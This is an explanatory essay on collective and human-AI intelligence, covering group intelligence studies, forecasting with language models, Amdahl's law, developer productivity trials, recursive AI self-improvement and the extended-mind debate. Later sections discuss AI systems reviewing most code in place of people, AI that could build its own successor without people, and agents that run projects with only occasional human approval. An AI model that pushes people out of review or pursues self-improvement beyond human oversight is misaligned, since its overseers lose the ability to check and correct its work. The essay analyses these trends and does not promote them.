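In 2010, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues tested whether groups have a general intelligence factor, as individuals do. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as brainstorming, solving visual puzzles and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in performance. This "collective intelligence" factor was only weakly related to the average or highest individual intelligence in the group. It was higher in groups whose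 members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and shared speaking turns more equally.

Credé and Howardson challenged this in 2017. They reanalysed the published data and argued that the factor explained little of how groups did on many of the tasks. They also showed that a few groups making little effort could produce such a factor. If 40 groups have unrelated scores on five tasks, and five of the groups then stop trying, those five will score badly on everything. Scores on the five tasks will then be correlated across the whole sample, and the analysis will produce a general factor that reflects only the five groups' lack of effort.

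Riedl, Kim and colleagues replied in 2021 with data from 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and it predicted performance on tasks they had not used to calculate it. How the group worked together mattered more than the skill of its members. The larger sample makes a chance result less likely, although two of the researchers, Woolley and Malone, had also worked on the original study. More data do not rule out differences in effort, since a group that always tries hard would also be better at most tasks. Whether effort should count as part of a group's ability is partly a matter of definition.

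The factor ranks groups against each other. It doesn't show that a group beats its best member, so a high-scoring group could still have done better by letting one person answer everything. The experiments also used small groups working for a few hours. Nobody has shown that a network of thousands has a general ability of this kind, and each success of a large network so far has depended on methods built for one task.

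### An AI system as a team member

An LLM can also take the place of a colleague. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. The participants spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units. Some worked alone and others worked in pairs of one person from research and one from the commercial side. A randomly chosen half had an LLM from the GPT-4 family.

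| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 (baseline) | +0.37 |
| Two people | +0.24 | +0.39 |

Expert judges rated the quality of the solutions, and the table shows how many standard deviations each average was above that of people working alone without AI. One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. The AI seems to have provided some of what a colleague from another department would have. Without it, researchers proposed mostly technical ideas and commercial staff mostly commercial ones, but with it both groups' proposals were more balanced.

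Adding a second person to someone who already had AI raised average quality by only 0.02. Perhaps the AI had already supplied what a partner would have added, or perhaps two people who consult the same model end up with the same ideas. Pairs with AI were still more likely than anyone else to produce a solution in the top tenth, which matters more than the average if a company needs only one good product. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it shows augmentation but can't show synergy. It also lasted only a day, too short for a team to learn much about working with the AI or for a person to miss what they would normally learn from a colleague.

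### Forecasting with people and machines

Forecasting is a good test of groups of people and machines, because everyone answers the same questions and their answers can be checked against what happened. In 2024 Schoenegger and colleagues averaged the forecasts of 12 LLMs on 31 yes-or-no questions and compared them with the forecasts of 925 people in a tournament. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy, though 31 questions are too few to detect a small one. Two of the models became more accurate when given the median human forecast, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better still.

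That last result fits the pattern from one-to-one pairs, where combining two answers statistically often produces synergy but letting one partner revise after seeing the other's answer often doesn't. When forecasts are combined mechanically, nobody has to decide which one to believe.

The best human forecasters are harder for LLMs to match than a crowd of volunteers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuing test called ForecastBench, reported in October 2025 that the best LLM was still less accurate than "superforecasters", people with an outstanding forecasting record. From the trend, the institute projected that LLMs would catch up around the end of 2026.

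Pooling forecasts from LLMs alone adds little because the models tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds. By the pooling formula, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth only 1.2 independent forecasters, and any number of similar models would be worth at most 1.3.

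Some of this correlation may be unavoidable, because when an event is a real surprise, every sensible forecaster, human or machine, will be wrong in the same direction. The human range also comes from other research rather than from people answering the same 568 questions, so the gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks.

Other kinds of question show the same tendency, however. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models for rough estimates of quantities. Averaging many answers from one model removed the random scatter, but not the model's underlying error on each question. Those errors correlated at 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. Better models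 will therefore improve each forecast, but may make it less useful to ask a second model.

Adding a few models to a crowd of people can improve its forecast more than adding hundreds of people, if the models make different mistakes from the people. Suppose three models, whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 with one another, join 100 people, whose errors have a correlation of 0.3. Suppose also that each model is as accurate as each person, and that people's errors are unrelated to the models'. The people are then equivalent to 3.3 independent forecasters and the models to 1.2, or 4.4 in total after rounding. The best weighted average has a typical error of 0.47 *s*, compared with 0.55 *s* for the people alone. Adding 900 more people instead would have left the error at 0.55 *s*. Real people and models share many sources, so the true gain will be smaller.

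### When everyone consults the same models

The advantage of a mixed crowd disappears if the people get their answers from the models. Each person's forecast may improve, because the models have more information than they do, but the correlation between people's forecasts rises towards the correlation between the models' forecasts. A network of people with AI could then gain almost nothing from having many members.

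Doshi and Hauser measured a similar trade-off in creative writing in 2024. They asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, others for up to five, and the rest worked without it. Readers who didn't know which stories had AI help rated those written with up to five AI ideas 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than those written without AI. The least creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI were also more similar to each other.

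Each writer therefore had a good reason to use the AI, even though readers ended up with a narrower range of stories. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because all the ideas came from one model with the same instructions, whereas in ordinary use people ask different questions and discuss the answers at length. But millions of people use the same few models, which tend to resemble each other.

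In science, narrowing would matter more, since researchers who all follow the same lead will also miss the same discoveries. Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for signs of this in 41.3 million natural science papers and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (*Nature*, January 2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI research covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, and scientists writing follow-up papers engaged with each other's work 22% less.

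The study compares scientists who chose to use AI with those who didn't, so it doesn't show that AI caused all of these differences. Ambitious scientists in well-funded fields may have adopted it first. Most of the papers also predate LLMs, when "using AI" usually meant training a program on a large dataset. This suggests that, unlike with the stories, scientists may have moved towards questions with plenty of data because the tools work best there. If so, even a wide variety of models would not bring them back to neglected topics.

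When the problem comes from a shared source of ideas, organisers can reduce it. They can ask people to record their own answers before seeing the AI's, as the doctors in the kidney trial did, and pool those first answers separately. They can also give members different models, though the high correlations between models limit the benefit. But answering first takes longer, and members given a weaker model for the sake of variety will individually make more mistakes.

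## Where the human becomes the bottleneck, and whether gains compound

However much an AI system, a network or a crowd contributes, somebody usually has to read the result and decide what to do with it. As machines get faster, this human work takes up a larger share of the total time, and eventually it limits how fast the whole job can be done.

### The limit set by the slow part

Engineers calculate this limit with Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. He pointed out in 1967 that adding processors to a computer does nothing for the steps of a program that have to run one after another. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a tool does a share *p* of it *s* times as fast. That share now takes *p*/*s*, and the rest still takes 1 − *p*. The total speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

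1/[(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*].

In an invented example, an analyst takes ten hours to produce a report. Drafting takes seven hours. Reading the draft closely, deciding what to recommend and getting colleagues to agree take an hour each. An AI system that drafts ten times as fast cuts drafting to 42 minutes, so the report takes 3.7 hours and the analyst finishes 2.7 times as fast. Even if drafting took no time, the other three hours would remain, and the analyst would finish only 3.3 times as fast.

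| Share of the job the tool does | Tool twice as fast | Ten times | A hundred times | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A tool that does 90% of a job ten times as fast helps more than one that does 70% of it instantly. The formula also gives the 6.7-fold limit on how much a computer could have sped up Licklider's work.

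After the analyst gets the AI, the three slow hours make up 81% of the job. Making the AI ten times faster again would raise the speed-up from 2.7 to 3.3, while halving the slow hours would raise it to 4.5. But those hours are hard to shorten. An AI can summarise the report for the analyst's colleagues, but they still have to decide what they think, and if they meet once a week, the report has to wait for the next meeting.

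Amdahl's law assumes that the part of the work that isn't sped up takes as long as before, but it may take longer. The analyst didn't write the new draft, so finding its weak points may take more time. If the three hours became six, the speed-up would fall to 1.5, and if they became more than 9.3, the AI would make the analyst slower.

The law can also understate the gain. An analyst who starts on another report while the AI is drafting can finish one every three hours, even though each still takes 3.7 hours from start to finish. Or the analyst might spend the saved time comparing five versions of the argument, as Engelbart hoped writers would. The report might then still take ten hours but be much better.

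### How fast people take in and give out information

Reading and deciding stay slow partly because people seem to be limited in how fast they can process information. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second. The paper counts the different actions a person could take in a given time, including only differences that matter to the task, and converts that number to bits.

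An advanced typist, for example, copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Meister gave The Transmitter a simpler calculation, in which the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which again comes to about 10 bits.

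| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

These figures, which Zheng and Meister collected from laboratory studies and competitions, vary tenfold, so "10 bits a second" gives only the order of magnitude. Their list also includes 39 bits a second for speech, from a study of 17 languages, although they calculate 13 for someone narrating a presentation in English. The senses take in far more than any of these rates. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and Zheng and Meister say nobody has explained why so little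 of this information affects what people do.

Other scientists mostly object to what the estimate leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that it omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or catch themselves when they trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He accepted the argument for conscious tasks, which include checking a report.

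Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains the low figure by separating choices from their execution. Someone solving a Rubik's cube may choose only a few moves a second, while their fingers and nervous system handle the grip, force and timing of each one. Only the choices count towards the 10 bits. Similarly, a few words can bring to mind a great deal that the speaker and listener both already know. The rate therefore measures how fast people choose, and is a poor guide to how much each choice achieves.

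A person's limited speed restricts checking a computer's work much more than asking for it, because checking involves far more information. A ten-word request contains perhaps 50 characters, or 50 bits at one bit per character, and a fast typist can enter it in five seconds. The person's verdict on the result may be a single bit, accept or reject, but they have to read the result first. Reading 100,000 words at 200 words a minute takes more than eight hours, and an LLM can write that much in a fraction of the time.

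Vinge hoped that closer interfaces between people and computers would produce superhuman intelligence. A brain implant could help someone who can't speak or type, and Jiang expects further gains from software that predicts the intended words and corrects errors. But once the interface is no longer the slowest step, the user still has to form the next thought and confirm that the computer has understood it. Zheng and Meister suggest, half jokingly, that communicating through an advanced implant may be about as fast as a phone call. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may never overcome this limit.

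That goes further than the evidence. Researchers measured these rates in people using their natural bodies, and Jiang acknowledges that people might have a faster stream of inner thought that nobody has measured yet. Proponents of the implants would still need to show that this stream exists, because a faster connection only helps if the person has more to send.

### Timing software developers

Programming gives some of the best field evidence on where people slow the work down, because developers adopted AI early and their tools record much of what they do. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, has run two trials with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

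In the first trial, from February to June 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), though they believed it had sped them up. The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI (38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both of these intervals include the possibility of no effect.

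METR does not trust the later estimates, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the other seven. The true saving is 15%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some developers from taking part, and those who ran several AI agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took.

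Developers' reluctance to give up AI shows what they expect from it, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be wrong. Speed may not be their only reason, since some find working without AI unpleasant. METR has considered randomly assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but even more people might then refuse to join.

### More code than people can review

A study of a whole company can show what happens after the code is written. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineering productivity should double within a year. The officer chose to measure productivity by counting pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can check before merging them. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802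 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average number per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Other causes may explain much of that increase, since the company did not assign AI to developers at random. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is a 46% increase, most of it associated with accumulated use rather than the initial switch. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

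The gain grew for months, as Engelbart would have predicted as people reorganised their work, but the tools also improved during that time. He and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by looking for jumps after each new model came out, but found an equally large jump in a month with no new model. So we can't tell from the data whether developers were learning or just getting better tools.

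The increase did not seem to come from splitting the work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Output rose about 44% in newer parts of the codebase and 12% in older parts, though the latter figure is statistically uncertain. Understanding why old code works as it does may be slow work that AI helps with less, but the newer parts also used more modern technology, which could explain some of the difference. The company also paid for the extra output, as its monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

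Review did not keep pace. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose 1.5 times.

| Code review at the company | Before | April 2026 or near it |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a person wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

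On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, and approved most of the extra ones without comment. Careful review was the slow part, and the company got past that limit mainly by letting AI systems do the reviewing.

The share of code changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It can't show much more than that, because the measure misses security holes, outages and code that nobody will understand well enough to repair in two years. The researchers also describe the company as unusually favourable for AI, so other firms may gain less.

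Evidence from other projects suggests that AI-generated code can both arrive in larger amounts and take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites a study by Duma and colleagues in which many AI-generated pull requests got no review. When people did get involved, they were often steering an AI agent rather than checking the code independently.

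He and colleagues summarise other studies of developers, whose results vary widely. Controlled experiments found that people completed isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. A study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers found that they made about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most, and a study in the public sector found no significant change. An isolated task doesn't require waiting for colleagues to review it or understanding old code, so I expect it to show a larger gain than a whole job.

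### Engelbart's team as a test

A bottleneck limits how much one tool can help with one job. But people can use the time they save to build a better tool, which may help them build the next one even faster. Engelbart planned to work this way.

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether tools that improve one another could lead to runaway growth. Hanson imagined a company that used its tools this way until it outgrew the rest of the economy, and said Engelbart had come closer than anyone to trying it. Engelbart had understood early that computer tools could improve one another, and he led a skilled team for years. In 1968 he showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of about 1,000 professionals. If any small group was going to pull ahead of the world through better tools, his team should have had a good chance, but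 it did not pull ahead.

Yudkowsky replied that the tools had barely improved the most important step in making new tools. Cutting and pasting helps a writer arrange words, but having a good idea depends on mental processes that nobody can see or edit. Someone who expects a word processor to make writers 20% more productive may have overestimated typing's share of the work tenfold, in which case the real gain is 2%. He compared this to a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) that optimizes its own code. The compiler may then run 50% faster, but it is no better at finding improvements, so the gain comes only once.

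He also thought a small team gets most of its progress from outside. If it makes only 1% of the technology it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by about 0.5%. Engelbart's group could improve its editing software, but it had to wait for companies to make faster computers.

Other participants answered that computing as a whole had compounded. Engineers could not design a modern chip without computers that run on earlier chips, and the Internet had helped them share what they learned. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity was progressing extremely fast compared with the rest of nature, but he was asking whether one project could progress extremely fast compared with humanity.

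I think each side was right about its own question. Engelbart's ideas spread and helped other people build better tools, but since everyone shared the benefit, his team gained no lasting lead. But his case is weak evidence about small groups in general. A team can fail to pull ahead because it lacks money, customers or luck, even if its tools improve one another. Some of his tools also required training that most people were unwilling to do, such as learning to type with one hand on a special keyboard.

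### When improvements feed on themselves

A simple sum shows how strong the feedback has to be. Suppose doubling people's productivity lets them make tools that bring another *r* doublings. Those bring *r*² more, then *r*³, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*) doublings.

| *r* | Total doublings | Final productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 times |
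| 0.5 | 2 | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 5 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Yudkowsky described an initial gain of 50% that leads to a further 10% and then 1%, which compound to about 67%, hardly more than the first gain. At the other end of the table, a small error in *r* changes the forecast enormously.

The sum gives the total gain but not how quickly it arrives, and it assumes that *r* stays the same. Amdahl's law is one reason *r* could fall, because each improvement to the fast part of the work leaves a larger share of the time in the slow part. *r* could also fall because research tends to get harder once people have made the easy discoveries. But a better tool may take over part of the slow work, which would raise *r*.

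*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same idea as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use to judge whether an outbreak will grow. The number is the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Improvements compound when it is above 1. A system can pass that point before anyone notices acceleration, and progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, for example because companies keep hiring researchers and buying chips. The speed of progress alone therefore can't show whether improvements are compounding.

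### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research is a likely place for strong feedback because AI helps improve itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful estimate so far of when AI progress would accelerate without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. In the paper's model, acceleration depends on three links that form a loop.

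The loop begins with research effort, which improves algorithmic efficiency, so researchers can train a model of the same ability with less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year, so they assume that doubling research inputs eventually doubles efficiency.

Greater efficiency then makes models more capable. In the paper's data, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score.

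Finally, more capable models help researchers get more done. If those 4.5 points doubled research effort again, *r* would be 1. Each point would have to increase research effort by about 15%.

Hardly anyone has measured this last link, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose 16 points. Early in that period, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff said in a survey that it made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which gives an *r* of roughly 0.6. Reaching the 15% threshold would have required about a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity over the same 16 points.

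At 0.6, the feedback is already strong enough that if a company doubled its research effort by hiring, gains in AI would eventually turn that into roughly a fivefold increase, but the gains would not keep accelerating by themselves.

The estimate is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues note that human work is only part of research, and cite an estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If computing power makes up the other two-thirds and AI doesn't increase it, a fourfold gain in human work raises total effort by only about 60%. But the gain may have come late. If all of it came with the last eight points, the recent rate would be twice the average.

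| Assumption about the fourfold gain | More research effort per point | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over 16 points and all research (Cunningham and colleagues) | 9% | 0.6 |
| Applies only to staff, a third of research | 3% | 0.2 |
| All came in the last 8 points | 19% | 1.1 |

The last two rows are illustrations rather than estimates, but neither is absurd, and they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been getting stronger and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It relies on staff's estimates of their own productivity, and METR's first trial showed that such estimates can be badly wrong.

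The other figures AI companies have published are hard to interpret too. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Line counts don't show whether the code is valuable, and He and colleagues found that code output can rise much faster than careful review.

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. That could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, and OpenAI's statement, as Cunningham and colleagues quote it, doesn't include the actual shares. The company presumably finds the tools worth the computing power, but the increase measures how much it uses them, not how much its research gains from them.

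Anthropic has also compared its models with human researchers at choosing a project's next step. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the people half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This comparison is more informative, because choosing what to try is one of the steps that Yudkowsky thought tools could not reach, but it still covers separate decisions rather than a whole research programme. Cunningham and colleagues describe results on AI research tests as mixed, with models generally beating people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but often failing at complex debugging.

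Besides people, computing power may be a bottleneck, and good data could also run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by You (2025) that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If AI makes researchers ten times faster at designing experiments, they may spend most of their time waiting for chips to run those experiments.

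Cunningham and colleagues show how progress in one part of AI development can then stall. If training a model involves two processes that each account for half of the computing cost, and AI improves only one of them, the total cost can fall by half at most. This is Amdahl's law again, with computing cost in place of time. Some processes also have a natural limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

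They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as whether a program runs faster, and less with new designs that can be judged only after an expensive training run. Ashby's mechanism leads to the same prediction. AI might therefore get rapidly better at optimising its own code while improving slowly at work that is harder to score. Higher earnings could relieve some of these shortages, because companies with better models can buy more chips and data, but data centres take time to build and local opposition has already stopped some of them.

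Forecasters disagree about how soon the feedback might become strong. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters whether effective compute, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without people. These forecasts concern different events, and Clark's could come true without rapid acceleration if the successor were only slightly better or took a long time to train.

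### When the person does less and less

Amdahl's law gives any company that wants to work faster a reason to remove people from the work. If people still do 30% of a job at their old pace, machines can make the whole job at most 3.3 times as fast. If people do only 1%, the limit rises to 100 times. A company that keeps people involved may therefore lose to a competitor that doesn't.

The share of time people spend is nevertheless a poor guide to whether they are still amplifying their intelligence. Ashby's engineer did little when he connected the noise meter, but that choice decided what the machine would search for. Someone who spends an hour a month directing an automated laboratory, and can tell whether it has found what they wanted, may have amplified their intelligence more than any developer in these studies. A person who approves every result without reading it adds nothing, even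 though they take part in every cycle.

Researchers could test whether a person still contributes by letting the AI make the person's decisions in a random half of projects and comparing the results by the person's own standards. If the results were just as good, the person would no longer be contributing to them. Comparing a person who uses AI with an unaided person would not reveal this, because the gap between them could be larger than ever. A system that builds its own successor without people is no longer intelligence amplification, even if people began the process and benefit from it.

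Choosing the goal is the part of the work that people have most reason to keep. But someone who sets goals over several rounds of improvement needs to understand what each round produced before choosing the next goal. If the system produces more in a day than they can read in a year, they will have to base that choice on summaries whose contents the system selected.

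## Whether people and machines form one thinking system

Someone who works from a machine's summaries depends on it heavily, so it may seem natural to call the two one thinking system. This could mean only that they are a useful unit to measure, because neither produces the result alone. It could also mean that they form an agent with its own beliefs and aims, or a conscious subject with its own experiences.

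Familiar groups show how much these claims differ. A rowing eight has a finishing time that no single rower has, so it makes sense to time the boat, but nobody thinks the boat has opinions. A company can keep to a policy that most of its staff dislike, which is some reason to call it an agent, but hardly anyone thinks it suffers when it loses money.

Test scores support only the claim about measurement. A formula can combine the separate judgments of a person and an AI system that have never had any contact, and the result can be better than either achieves alone. Such synergy is therefore not enough to make the two a single mind.

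*The Library Theorem* (2026) calculates that an LLM gains an exponential advantage from an indexed store of files, and concludes from this that the model and its files are "a different cognitive system" rather than a model with a tool. But the advantage would be just as large if the files were only a tool, so philosophers who think that tools can be part of a mind need an argument that does not rest on performance.

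### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument that people and machines can form one thinking system comes from *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). It begins with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to rotate a shape 90 degrees in their heads, but only about 0.3 seconds to choose the button and have the computer rotate it, and they often use the button to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's rotation as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no relevant difference between the implant and the button except their location.

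In "The Extended Mind", Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that when part of the world does something we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the person's thinking. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed this before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what the memory does for Inga.

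A sceptic could say that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address. Clark and Chalmers reply that this step is as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a Twin Otto with an identical brain, who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, so on their view his belief differs from Otto's, and the difference is in the notebook.

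They list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant;
- he can get at the information easily;
- he trusts what he reads automatically;
- he consciously accepted the information at some point, and wrote it down for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether a person must have consciously endorsed something in the past to believe it, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing. They did not require perfect access, because Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep, just as Otto can't read his notebook in the shower. The connection doesn't have to be fast either. If damage to Inga's brain had slowed her recall, she would still believe what she could remember.

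### Search engines and LLMs

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably fail several of these conditions, unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Smartphones have since made such reliance and skill common.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | Search engine | LLM assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Yes | For some users and subjects | For some users and subjects |
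| Easy access | Yes | For simple facts, but harder for someone who doesn't know what to search for | Usually, in ordinary language |
| Automatic trust | Yes | Often unwise, because sources conflict | Often unwise, because the model makes mistakes |
| Accepted earlier | Yes | Only for pages the user has read and accepted | Only for saved notes and answers the user has accepted |

The condition of automatic trust causes the most trouble, because a careless user meets it better than a careful one. An LLM would count as part of a doctor's mind if the doctor accepted all its diagnoses, but not if the doctor checked each one. Margondai and colleagues conclude that someone who uses an LLM well consults it, and that it does not strictly become part of their mind. They prefer the term "AI extender", which Hernández-Orallo and Vold introduced in 2019 and which does not require automatic trust. An AI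 extender adapts to its user and has abilities of its own, so it carries risks that a notebook does not. The user's own ability may weaken, or somebody may manipulate the user through it.

The condition may be too strict even for memory. People go back to check whether they locked the door, but nobody concludes from this that their memory is outside their mind. Clark returned to the subject in 2025 and argued that generative AI can in principle become part of an extended mind. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he added that users need "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits which ensure that delegating thinking improves their own thinking rather than degrading it. One way to reconcile these habits with the original condition is to apply the condition to each subject separately. Someone might accept an LLM's spelling corrections without checking them, having found them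 reliable for years, but look up every legal case it cites.

An LLM is also hard to treat as a store of beliefs because, unlike Otto's notebook, which gives the same address every time, it composes a new answer to each question, and two answers may disagree. If a user asks why the upstairs radiators are cold and the answer is trapped air on Monday but a stuck valve on Tuesday, it is hard to say which the user believed before asking.

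The Tetris example fits LLMs better because it concerns a process of thinking rather than a stored belief. A writer who drafts a sentence, reads the model's version, changes half of it and asks again works much like a player who turns shapes on the screen. But the model also proposes ideas that the writer may not have had, whereas the button has no part in deciding which way to turn the shape. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo coined the word "midtended" for such hybrid work in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They place it between intended creation, which a person directs from within, and extended processes, which carry a person's thinking into outside things.

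It may also be unclear which partner extends the other. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, built an LLM system called Digital Andy to answer questions about Clark's philosophy. They stored 58 of his publications, nearly a million words, in a searchable database. When a user asks a question, a separate program finds the most relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The database resembles Otto's notebook, so they asked whether it extends the model's memory.

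Smart and colleagues found two reasons to doubt that Digital Andy was an extended system. The first was that the model had already learned something about Clark's work in training, so the database might be redundant. They did not think this mattered as long as the passages from the database influenced the answers, since a person who could do a sum in their head may still do it on paper. The more serious problem was that Otto decides to open his notebook, but the model never decided to search. The program received the question, ran the search, called the model and delivered the answer, so one could equally say that the model extended the program. They therefore concluded that Digital Andy was not an extended system, although they did not all agree that this problem was so important. They noted that it does not arise for newer models, which decide for themselves when to search.

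People who work with AI agents face the same question. A person who asks a chatbot for help and uses the answer resembles Otto consulting his notebook. When an agent runs a project for a week and occasionally asks someone to approve a step, the process begins and ends with the agent. If the part in control is the one being extended, the person who approves the steps is closer to being an extension of the agent.

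### Being connected and being a part

Adams and Aizawa argue in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that Clark confuses being connected to a thinker with being part of one. They joke that, on his view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is connected to a mathematician. The nerves that make a muscle contract are connected to the muscle, but they are not part of it. Likewise, even if Otto always carries his notebook and trusts it completely, that does not make it part of his memory.

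The main reply is that Clark and Chalmers don't argue from the connection alone. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), Clark answered that asking whether a pencil is itself a thinking thing makes as little sense as asking the same about a single neuron. He asks instead whether either belongs to a larger process that does the thinking. A close connection matters because it lets the notebook serve as memory. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument for the extended mind rests on this confusion.

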